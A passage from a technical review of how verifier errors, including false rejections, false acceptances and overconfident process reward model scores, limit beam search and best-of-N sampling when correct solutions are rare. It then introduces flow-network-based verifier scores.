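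The risk probably varies from step to step. In the seating puzzle, most of it may lie in the first step, since the rest is routine once Ana has a fixed chair. If one step of a 20-step solution carries a 30% risk and the other nineteen carry 0.5% each, the solution survives 64% of the time. Most of the loss then comes from steps where viable continuations are rare.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for programs that solve logic puzzles by trying a choice and going back if it fails. If a model wrongly rejects a viable state with probability a, a path to the solution survives m checks with probability (1 − a)^m. Wrongly keeping a dead state only adds extra search, because the program can still return to the alternatives. In beam search, keeping a wrong prefix can also lose a solution, because it takes a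 place in the beam that a viable prefix could have had.

Keeping more prefixes helps. For a beam of width w, Joo and Klabjan replace the chance that one non-viable prefix outscores the viable ones with the chance that at least w do. With one viable prefix among 16 and a lead of two units, keeping four prefixes instead of one cuts the actual chance of losing the viable prefix from 41% to 11%. Still, an 11% chance of loss at each of ten steps would leave only about 30% of searches with a viable prefix.

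### What independent normal noise leaves out

Joo and Klabjan say that their noise assumption is "not intended to model all verifier errors". Its most important omission is probably that similar prefixes tend to get similar errors. Eleven of the 15 wrong traces in the seating example count the chairs as if they were in a row. A verifier that misses this mistake in one trace may well miss it in all eleven.

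When wrong prefixes share scoring errors, they have fewer independent chances to score high by luck. If half of the noise variance is common to all 15 wrong prefixes, the highest-scoring one is only 1.2 units above the group's average score instead of 1.7. But the shared error can also raise the whole group at once, so that wrong prefixes fill all four places in the beam. A wider beam then gives less protection than the independent-noise calculation suggests.

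Shared errors also limit how much averaging repeated checks helps. If a generative verifier averaged four checks with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error would halve, and the viable prefix would outscore all 15 others about 97% of the time instead of 59%. But Arbuzov's formula for averages shows that averaging doesn't remove the part of the error common to all the checks. If half of the error variance is common, four checks reduce the standard deviation by only about a fifth.

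Normally distributed errors are also light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors have such light tails and are independent of true quality, selecting for ever higher scores still leads to arbitrarily high true quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-N selection with several error distributions. Performance never falls as N grows when errors are normal, but it eventually does when they are heavy-tailed, because sooner or later some candidate gets an enormous score by mistake.

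More samples can also do harm without extreme errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Even with normally distributed scores, wrong answers can win despite a lower average if their scores vary enough. Suppose viable prefixes score two units higher on average, but the noise on wrong prefixes is 1.5 times as large. The best of 240 wrong prefixes then averages 4.2 units, while the best of 16 viable ones averages 3.8. Wrong attempts could easily have noisier scores if they are more varied than correct ones and the verifier has seen fewer examples of each kind.

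Joo and Klabjan also added independent normal noise to the scores of a real process reward model during beam search on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by 12.7% relative to the noise-free result, and a standard deviation of 3 reduced it by 16.9%. The generator, a small Qwen model, solves about 70% of such problems without search, so viable prefixes were probably plentiful. The theorems predict much larger losses when viable prefixes are rare.

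### Small errors that add up in sampling

A solution can also be lost when a verifier steers a generator that writes a single trace. At each step, the sampler multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next step by the verifier's score for the resulting prefix, then draws a step in proportion to the product. If the scores are exact values and rewards are right-or-wrong, this produces only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the generator would.

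Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a small relative error spoils this. The generator writes strings of length H from the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability. A string is correct if it contains no c, so a prefix of h letters without a c has the true value (2/3)^(H−h). Suppose the verifier overrates every such prefix ending in the letter a by a factor of 1 + e, and scores all others correctly. The sampler then chooses a with probability (1 + e)/(2 + e) instead of 1/2.

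With e = 10%, that probability is 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, about half a standard deviation, and the sampler puts 19% of its probability on the wrong strings. In a string of 10,000 letters, the shift is nearly five standard deviations, and the misplaced probability is 98%. The shift grows in proportion to H, while the standard deviation grows only with √H, so the distortion grows roughly as e√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

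The verifier gives a score of zero to any prefix containing c, so every string generated in this example is still correct, but the solutions are less varied. At H = 100, the string of all b's becomes about 130 times less likely than it should be. A greedy search using the same scores would write a at every position, so the 10% error would eliminate all other solutions.

Scores that lag by one symbol can be just as harmful. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, each 1 in a string of zeros and ones adds to the reward, and the target distribution contains 73% ones. The verifier gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one symbol earlier. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the truth, but they carry no information about the symbol the sampler is choosing, so the output is half ones, as it would be without a verifier.

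These examples measure error as a ratio. A small absolute error guarantees very little when successes are rare. Suppose only one 40-bit string is correct, and the verifier scores every prefix in the first half as zero and every later prefix exactly. Its error is at most about one in a million, because that is the highest true value of any prefix in the first half. But its scores don't help the sampler choose the first 20 bits, so the sampler would need about a million attempts to get them right.

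Beam search can fail even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which one opening always earns a tiny reward and another very rarely earns the full reward. The first has twice the expected reward of the second, so beam search discards the second unless the beam is extremely wide. The example requires graded rewards, however. If answers are either right or wrong and the search considers every possible next step, the best step has at least the average value of all the steps, so a search with exact values never moves from a viable prefix to a dead end.

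### Scores that agree with each other

Errors accumulate in the a, b, c example because the scores are inconsistent with each other. The true value of a prefix equals the average value of its possible next prefixes, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues call scores consistent if they satisfy this equation at every prefix, even if they are wrong. In the example with e = 10%, a prefix ending in b gets its correct value, but the average score of its possible next prefixes is 5% higher.

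If the scores are consistent, they are the exact value function of some target distribution, though possibly not the intended one. The sampler draws exactly from that distribution, so its output is wrong only to the extent that the distribution differs from the intended one. That difference depends on the scores of finished traces. Errors at intermediate steps cannot add up, because consistency ties each intermediate score to the final ones.

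Rohatgi and colleagues express this as two bounds. Let κ be the largest factor by which any score is too high or too low. If the sampler draws exactly in proportion to its products, the share of misplaced probability is at most

$$H\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}\quad\text{in general, and}\quad \sqrt{2\ln\kappa}\quad\text{for consistent scores.}$$

With κ = 1.1, the second bound is 44% for a trace of any length, while the first exceeds 100% at three steps and so guarantees nothing. Consistency does not correct the underlying errors, though. If scores can be wrong by a factor of ten, which can easily happen when successes are rare, the second bound also exceeds 100%.

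A verifier that learns its values by regression scores each prefix separately, so its scores need not be consistent with one another. They would be consistent if it had unlimited data and fit perfectly, since it would then recover the true values. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an alternative that guarantees consistency by building the score from the ratio between the probabilities that two language models give to each step, though they note that such scores may be harder to learn. A generative verifier that checks each prefix afresh could also give inconsistent scores, as a discriminative one can.

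## What verifiers have been measured to get wrong on hard problems

Beam search should help most on hard problems. If only a few first steps can lead to a correct solution, a verifier that recognises them saves the generator from finishing solutions that start with the others. Yu and colleagues tested whether real verifiers provide this benefit by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions independently, without a verifier.

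### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues used two small open models as generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, which they fine-tuned on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained two kinds of verifier, both with squared error, the loss that Hong and colleagues also used for their pointwise baseline. The outcome-trained verifier started as a copy of the generator and learned from 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem to predict whether the beginning of a solution would lead to the right answer. The other was a process reward model (PRM) trained on the step labels in the public Math-Shepherd data.

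A beam search that keeps 32 prefixes ends with 32 finished solutions, so it was compared with 32 independent samples. The search takes more compute, because the generator proposes eight next steps for every prefix kept. The measure was coverage, which does not depend on whether a verifier could pick out the correct solution at the end.

The table shows the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last row, neither the generator nor the verifier had trained on level-5 problems.

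| Problem difficulty | Outcome-trained, 1 solution | Outcome-trained, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

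Both verifiers help at every difficulty level with one finished solution but hurt at every level with 32. At 32, the loss with the outcome-trained verifier grows steadily with difficulty, while the PRM's loss peaks at level 4, perhaps because repeated sampling solves fewer level-5 problems and there is less accuracy to lose. Yu and colleagues suspect that the PRM did worse than the outcome-trained verifier because of noisy and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data.

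Some of the loss comes from how beam search works. Its 32 solutions often share early steps, so one bad choice near the start can spoil all of them. Independent samples have higher coverage partly because all 32 fail only if each goes wrong separately. A user who wants a single answer must still pick one of the samples, and Brown and colleagues' results show how many correct solutions go unused at that point. The table therefore shows that the search discarded solutions the generator could find without help, but it doesn't prove that repeated sampling gives users better answers.

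Proposing more candidate steps did not fix this. Coverage stayed flat or fell when the search still kept eight prefixes. Yu and colleagues also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, viable prefixes turned up on more problems, but the verifier's chance of keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or declined. Normally distributed noise of equal size on every candidate's score should not produce a decline at a single step, so the wrong prefixes probably had noisier scores than the viable ones, or a few of them had extreme errors.

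### Viable prefixes that the verifier dropped

Yu and colleagues then traced failed searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They tested whether each candidate was viable by running rollouts from it, 4 per candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They attributed a failure to the generator if no candidate at some step was viable, and to the verifier if viable candidates existed but the search dropped all of them. They attributed 77% to 89% of failures to the verifier, depending on the model and the problems. They traced failures only for the outcome-trained verifier.

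The verifier's share was somewhat lower on MATH (77% to 80%) than on the easier GSM8K (84% to 89%). The test may explain the difference. A prefix with a 1% success rate usually fails all 16 rollouts, so if the verifier dropped the only such prefix, the test would count the failure as the generator's. The test can also overstate the verifier's share, because a prefix that succeeded in one of 16 rollouts might well not have led to a correct solution even if the search had kept it.

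Failures were most common at steps where few of the candidates were viable, but chance alone would produce this pattern. A search that kept 8 of 64 candidates at random would discard every viable one 76% of the time if two were viable, but only 9% of the time if 16 were.

In another experiment, they replaced the eight highest-scoring candidates at the same selection points with a random draw that favoured high scores. In the loosest version, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. This nearly random choice kept a viable prefix more often than the verifier's top eight did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on level-5 problems outside the training data, so the gap was wider on harder problems. The top eight may have been near-copies of each other that all failed together, while a random draw picks more varied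 candidates, so the result need not mean that viable prefixes scored below average.

The same verifier seems to judge finished solutions better than unfinished ones. Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each candidate once, then ranked the candidates by the verifier's score for the completed solution. With this ranking, the search kept a viable prefix more often in all four settings. The gain was 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on level-4 problems outside the training data.

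### Tree search with a better verifier

The verifiers in those experiments were fairly crude. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a stronger pair, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the Qwen team's PRM, trained on filtered labels, as the verifier. They averaged accuracy over 23 mathematical benchmarks.

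| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, using the verifier's score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Perfect choice among 8 solutions | 79.8% |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although tree search generated considerably more text. Greedy search was significantly worse, and giving it 20 candidates per step instead of 6 did not help. Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as beam search. It completes unfinished solutions and averages the verifier's scores for the results, rather than using the verifier's scores for the unfinished solutions themselves. A method that always extended the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree did far worse, at 46.0%, but it also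 finished fewer solutions than the others.

These averages mix easy and hard benchmarks, so they show little about what happens when correct solutions are rare. The last row shows that a perfect verifier choosing among the eight solutions would have scored 7.1 percentage points higher than best-of-8, while the actual verifier beat a plain majority vote by only 1.3 points.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the failure of tree search to the verifier's scores for early steps. The correlation between the verifier's scores and the correctness of the final answer is about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. The correlation is also lower on benchmarks unlike the verifier's training data.

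But the correlation should fall even for a perfect verifier. Suppose a verifier always gives the exact success rate. If half of the prefixes near the end succeed 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the correlation between its scores and the outcomes is 0.8. If the success rates ten steps earlier are 60% and 40%, because much can still change, the correlation is 0.2. Part of the measured decline therefore comes from the solutions being unfinished, and the figures do not show how much comes from the verifier's errors. The figures also pool all the problems. If a verifier recognised easy problems but gave the same score to every prefix of a problem, its scores would correlate well with outcomes but be useless for search.

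A verifier can also misdirect a search while scoring every step correctly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a number theory problem on which beam search kept expanding a recurrence in correct steps without reaching the argument about primes and divisibility that the solution needed. The verifier scored only whether each step was correct, so its scores did not favor decisive steps over true but useless ones, and better error detection would not change that.

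### Correct solutions rejected

When a search drops a viable prefix, the verifier may have scored that prefix too low or competing prefixes too high. Studies that collect accept-or-reject verdicts can distinguish these errors.

*Variation in Verification* tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier. Every generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all generators. For each problem, every verifier judged eight solutions from each generator, four correct and four wrong where enough of each existed, and wrote out its checks before giving a verdict. The study reports acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong solutions, so the scarcity of correct solutions on hard problems cannot by itself lower either rate.

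Verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct solutions as problems got harder, in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier of this kind that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The arithmetic for the seating puzzle showed that constant error rates could explain some of the trouble with rare successes, but this verifier's error rate was much higher on hard problems.

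Mistakes in the verifiers' own solutions explain part of the rise in false rejections. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. The verifiers were all general-purpose models prompted to judge, not scorers trained by regression or ranking, so the training objective that Hong and colleagues blame cannot be the cause here.

Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found a wrong step in 32.2% of OlympiadBench solutions with correct answers, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. The share was higher on harder problems for every generator. A careful verifier ought therefore to reject many olympiad solutions with correct answers. Brown and colleagues' hand check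 did find sound reasoning behind correct answers, but it covered grade-school problems, so it is limited evidence about harder ones.

However, flawed reasoning cannot explain all false rejections. A discriminative verifier that the Qwen team trained on rollout labels rejected most of the olympiad solutions in which annotators had found no errors. In an example from Xie and colleagues, their baseline verifier, also trained on rollout labels, gave a low score to a step that correctly converts 212 in base three to 23.

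Trained verifiers can reject many correct solutions on easy problems too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated error rates on grade-school problems for two reward models, which are discriminative verifiers that score complete solutions. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. The other, a Llama model, rejected 32.4% and accepted 21.6%. Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong solutions in this test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. The figures also depend on the experimenters' cut-off for accepting a solution. A lower cut-off would have accepted more correct and wrong solutions without changing how the models ranked them.

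More capable models still write verifiers that reject many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks, such as updating a customer's account or repairing software. They ran each program on hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones. The programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Every model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Those written by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

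In one case, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker for a banking task and left a harmless query, which the task allowed, off its list of permitted operations. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that had mistaken assumptions or bugs and rejected every solution to their task, including the standard one. Most false rejections therefore don't show a bias against unusual solutions. The study also doesn't sort tasks by how often a generator solves them. It is evidence that current models write overly strict checkers, but weaker evidence about rare solutions.

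### Wrong solutions accepted

The evidence is less clear on whether verifiers also accept more wrong solutions on hard problems. *Variation in Verification* found no consistent trend for ordinary instruction-tuned models, but found that two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering got worse at rejecting wrong solutions as problems got harder. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same decline for a language model prompted to look for errors in ProcessBench solutions.

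The strength of the generator made a larger difference. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong ones tend to write coherent solutions with a single hidden mistake, such as a missed case. A stronger generator therefore makes correct solutions less rare, but its errors are harder to catch.

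Verifiers are also more lenient towards solutions that resemble their own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The study tested only prompted models, but this leniency may also affect trained verifiers, since Yu and colleagues' outcome-trained verifier began as a copy of its generator.

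*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested verification on 21 proofs that experts had judged. Language models accepted some flawed proofs because the proofs looked rigorous and were in areas where the models' knowledge was weak. A verifier that checked step by step failed to confirm three of the valid proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used over 500 hours of human labour to produce step-by-step labels for recent open-ended problems, and found that most open verifiers, both PRMs and generative ones, performed worse than closed models.

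ProcessBench allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of verifier on the same solutions. The next table gives F1 scores collected in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), with the problem sets ordered roughly from easy to hard. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
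|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (discriminative) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (discriminative) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o (generative) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini (generative) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

All four models do worse on harder problems. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, GPT-4o lost 26 points, the much smaller Qwen PRM lost 16, and the reasoning model o1-mini lost 11. If the discriminative objective were the main reason for failure on hard problems, the discriminative verifiers should show the steepest declines, but they don't consistently do so. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size and training data.

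### Scores that promise too much

PRM scores are also unreliable on hard problems, and most of the error is overestimation. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had six generators complete many prefixes several times and compared the share of correct completions for each prefix with the Qwen PRM's score. A verifier is calibrated if prefixes with a score of, say, 0.3 succeed 30% of the time. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, 8.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's attempts were correct. The PRM's scores for its prefixes were off by an average of 35 percentage points, and overestimates made up 97% of the squared error.

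The average error was larger on AIME than on MATH for five of the six generators. Park and colleagues write that weak generators make the overestimation worse. Their MATH results support this, with an error of 28 points for the smallest Llama model and 10 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But on AIME, the largest errors, 48 and 51 points, were for two generators trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one of which solved more AIME problems than any other generator tested. The smallest error, 24 points, was for the small Llama model, which solved almost nothing. Perhaps fluent reasoning earns high scores whether or not it reaches the right answer, which would fit the finding that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to spot.

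Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, repeated the measurement with the same verifier and generators. They found average errors of 17 to 44 points on MATH and 56 to 77 points on AIME, again almost entirely overestimates. They used Park and colleagues' calibration data, so their errors probably differ in size from Park's because the two groups computed the scores differently.

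Two features of the test inflate the massive false acceptance that these numbers seem to show. First, the PRM isn't given the identity of the model that will continue the prefix, so it cannot give the right success rate for both a weak generator and a strong one. Second, the Qwen team trained it on labels that a judge of step correctness had to confirm. A verifier trained this way should give "put Ana in any chair" a high score even if the generator then fails 99 times out of 100. Park and colleagues count that score as an overestimate, but a high score is what keeps a rare viable path in the search.

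A poorly calibrated verifier can still rank solutions well. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, so a verifier that inflated every score but kept their order would choose the same solutions. But the order on AIME was not very good. Picking the top-scoring solution out of 64 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 8.9% to 11.7%, a gain of fewer than two problems out of sixty.

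Inflated scores do direct harm when a system uses them to decide how long to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, it needs 90 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. A verifier that estimates the success rate at 90% would stop the system after two. Park and colleagues found that with the PRM's raw scores, their system stopped too early in this way. It wrote about one solution per MATH problem instead of up to 64, and the small Llama model answered 23% of problems correctly instead of 48%. After they retrained the PRM's last layer to predict success rates cautiously, the system used 64% of the full budget and answered 46% correctly.

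Such recalibration works less well where success is rarest. Ma and colleagues note that its training targets come from a limited number of rollouts and are noisy when success rates are close to zero. They also note that it can't fix a verifier whose ranking is already unreliable.

### Which error matters more when successes are rare

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong solutions or rejects correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because the notation differs. Language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong solutions. On one set of MATH problems, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Tests written by people for computer code tend to let wrong programs through, while tests written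 by models tend to reject correct ones. The survey also cites a result in which simple tricks, such as inserting a meaningless pattern, fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers held up.

The survey mainly covers verifiers that supply rewards for training, many of which are given a reference answer. Its conclusion about the variety of errors also applies when verifiers are used to choose among solutions, but its error rates may not.

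How much each kind of error matters depends on how rare correct solutions are. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones, 89% of the traces it accepts are correct when half of all traces are correct, but only 7% are when one trace in a hundred is correct. The next table shows the effect of improving one error rate at a time, and includes the two reward models from *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The last column is for a batch like the seating puzzle's, with one correct trace and 15 wrong ones, when the system returns a random accepted trace.

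| Verifier (accepts correct / accepts wrong) | Acceptances that are right, p = 50% | Acceptances that are right, p = 1% | Returns the one correct trace in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 89% | 7% | 41% |
| No false rejections: 100% / 10% | 91% | 9% | 51% |
| Half the false acceptances: 80% / 5% | 94% | 14% | 56% |
| AceMath-7B-RM: 60.8% / 2.0% | 97% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama reward model: 67.6% / 21.6% | 76% | 3% | 19% |

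Halving false acceptances helps more than eliminating false rejections. AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost two in five correct traces, but it accepts so few wrong ones that it still returns the right answer more often than the verifier that accepts 80% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones (the 80%/10% verifier). These rows assume that error rates measured on easy problems hold on hard ones, but the evidence on false rejection makes that doubtful. If the 80%/10% verifier accepted only 51% of correct traces, the share of its accepted traces that are correct would drop from 7% to 5% at p = 1%.

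Hong and colleagues stress that verifiers give low scores to correct but unpromising traces. But when a system chooses among finished solutions and there are 99 wrong traces for every correct one, high scores for a few wrong traces do at least as much damage.

A verifier's measured usefulness also depends on how often the generator is right. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy improves by sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. Across 144 pairs of models, it predicted the actual improvement well with up to ten attempts per problem, and less well with three. For the verifier that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the gain is 39 points when the generator's accuracy is 50%, peaks at 48 points at 26%, and shrinks to 6 points at 1%.

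*Variation in Verification* found that two very different verifiers, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, each added at most about 10 points on the hardest and the easiest problems. Separate measurements show that verifiers accept a smaller share of correct solutions on hard problems, which is evidence that they get worse there. The small gain on hard problems doesn't add to that evidence, because a verifier with constant error rates would also add little at both extremes.

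How much worse one kind of error is than the other also depends on what the system does after the verdict. In the logic puzzles of Phua and colleagues, wrongly keeping a state that can't lead to a solution only wastes time, and they prove a limit on how much. Wrongly rejecting viable states lowered the share of puzzles solved, almost exactly as their formula for compounding false rejections predicts.

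*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes the opposite situation, a system that writes olympiad proofs in ordinary language and stops working on a problem once its verifier accepts a proof. A false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection only prolongs it. The system therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions of the model, call it correct. In an audit of 300 proofs, this panel had accepted 25, of which an independent jury found 23 correct. Adding eight judgments from a third, more lenient version ruled out only two of the accepted proofs, both of them correct.

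## Flow as a score: adding up the continuations

A prefix whose correct endings are rare has a low success rate, so even a perfectly trained regression or ranking verifier gives it a low score. The score is accurate, but it can make a search discard its only path to a solution. Hong and colleagues want a score that stays high as long as the prefix has at least one correct ending. They take it from generative flow networks, a method first used for designing molecules.

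### Flow networks

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, wanted a model that proposes drug-like molecules. The model builds each molecule piece by piece, and a reward function then estimates how well the finished molecule binds to a target protein. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which a model can do by building the same molecule every time. Chemists would rather test a varied batch, because the reward is only an estimate. The model therefore learns to build each molecule x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

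$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x')$$

The model has to make its early choices long before it receives any reward, and flow measures how much reward lies beyond each choice. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) compares flow to a liquid that enters at the empty molecule, divides at every choice and leaves at the finished molecules, in amounts equal to their rewards. No liquid is lost, so the flow into each unfinished molecule equals the flow out of it. If the model picks each next piece with probability proportional to the flow through that choice, it produces each finished molecule with probability proportional to that molecule's reward.

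Written solutions form a tree, because only one sequence of steps leads to a given prefix. Conservation then takes a simple form:

$$F(s)=\sum_{s'\in\text{children of }s}F(s'),\qquad F(\text{finished trace})=R(\text{finished trace})$$

The flow of a prefix is the total reward of all finished traces that begin with it, as we can see by expanding the sum until every trace is finished.

Suppose the correct trace among the 16 for the seating puzzle gets a reward of 10 and each wrong one gets 0.1, the values that Hong and colleagues use. The total flow is then 11.5. Suppose also that the correct trace and three of the wrong ones begin with "put Ana in any chair". That opening has a flow of 10.3, and all the others together have 1.2. A sampler that chooses in proportion to flow picks the Ana opening 90% of the time and then the correct continuation 97% of the time, so it returns the correct trace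 87% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice among the 16 traces.

In one test on molecules, the flow network of Bengio and colleagues found more than 1,500 distinct core structures with a reward above 8, while a method that searches by random modification found fewer than 100. But during training the model could look up the rewards of up to a million molecules, and the rewards were graded, so a mediocre molecule's reward could help the model find better ones. Answers to mathematical problems are either right or wrong. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues warn that learning becomes intractable if the rewarded objects share no structure that would help the learner guess where to find more.

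Molecules can also be double counted, because the same molecule can be assembled in many orders. Flow networks correct for this by dividing the molecule's reward among the paths that lead to it. In a tree of text, only one path leads to each trace, so no correction is needed. But if a correct solution can be worded in fifty ways, the tree contains fifty correct traces, and each adds its full reward to the flow.

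### Flow as a kind of value

Flow is closely related to the values that reinforcement learning already uses. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove that the logarithm of flow is the optimal value in a variant of reinforcement learning that pays the model a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is the entropy of each choice, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly over many options. On a tree, the model also earns log R at the end of each trace, and the optimal value V satisfies

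$$V(s)=\log\sum_{s'}e^{V(s')},\qquad V(s)=\log F(s)$$

The entropy bonus rewards a prefix for having many continuations, even wrong ones. A prefix with one wrong ending has a flow of 0.1 and a log flow of −2.3. A prefix with ten wrong endings has a flow of 1 and a log flow of 0. The difference of 2.3 is ln 10, the entropy of a uniform choice among ten options.

Flow can also be written as an average. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds on an observation in the molecule paper about a policy that chooses each next step with equal probability. If every prefix has four possible next steps and ten steps remain, there are 4^10 endings, and the flow is 4^10 times the average reward that this policy earns. If the number of options varies, each ending's reward must be multiplied by the number of options at every step on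 the way to it before averaging. He and colleagues trained models to estimate only this average, and the models generated DNA sequences, RNA sequences and molecules about as well as standard flow networks did.

An ordinary value weights each ending's reward by the probability that the generator produces that ending, while flow gives every ending the same weight. This makes flow attractive when correct endings are rare. If a correct ending has a reward of 10 and the generator produces it once in a thousand attempts, it adds 0.01 to the prefix's expected reward but 10 to its flow.

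But equal weights have a drawback, because wrong endings vastly outnumber correct ones. A prefix with only twenty two-way choices left has about a million endings. If one is correct, it contributes 10 to the flow, and the wrong ones together contribute about 105,000, so the full flow of a prefix would mostly measure how much text can still follow it.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses flow to train a generator. It multiplies each reward by the original model's probability of writing the trace, which turns the sum for a problem back into an average. It also learns a total flow for each problem, but when *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced this total with random noise, accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned total. Hong and colleagues leave the sum unweighted but count only the endings they sampled.

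### How the verifier is trained

The method, called ARTS after the paper's title, leaves the generator unchanged. The training data consist of 16 traces per problem, plus one extra continuation from each of about half the intermediate steps, chosen at random. The continuations do not branch again.

They estimate the compute at about 1.5 times that of the original traces. That seems too low if every branch runs to a final answer. A ten-step trace has nine intermediate steps, and branching half of them adds 22.5 steps on average, for a total of 3.25 times the original length.

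Every finished trace gets its reward of 10 or 0.1. For each prefix s in the resulting tree, training compares the predicted flow with the sum of the predicted flows of its observed children:

$$L=\text{average over } s \text{ of }\Big(\log F(s)-\log\!\!\sum_{s'\in\text{observed children}}\!\!F(s')\Big)^2+\lambda L_{\text{leaf}}$$

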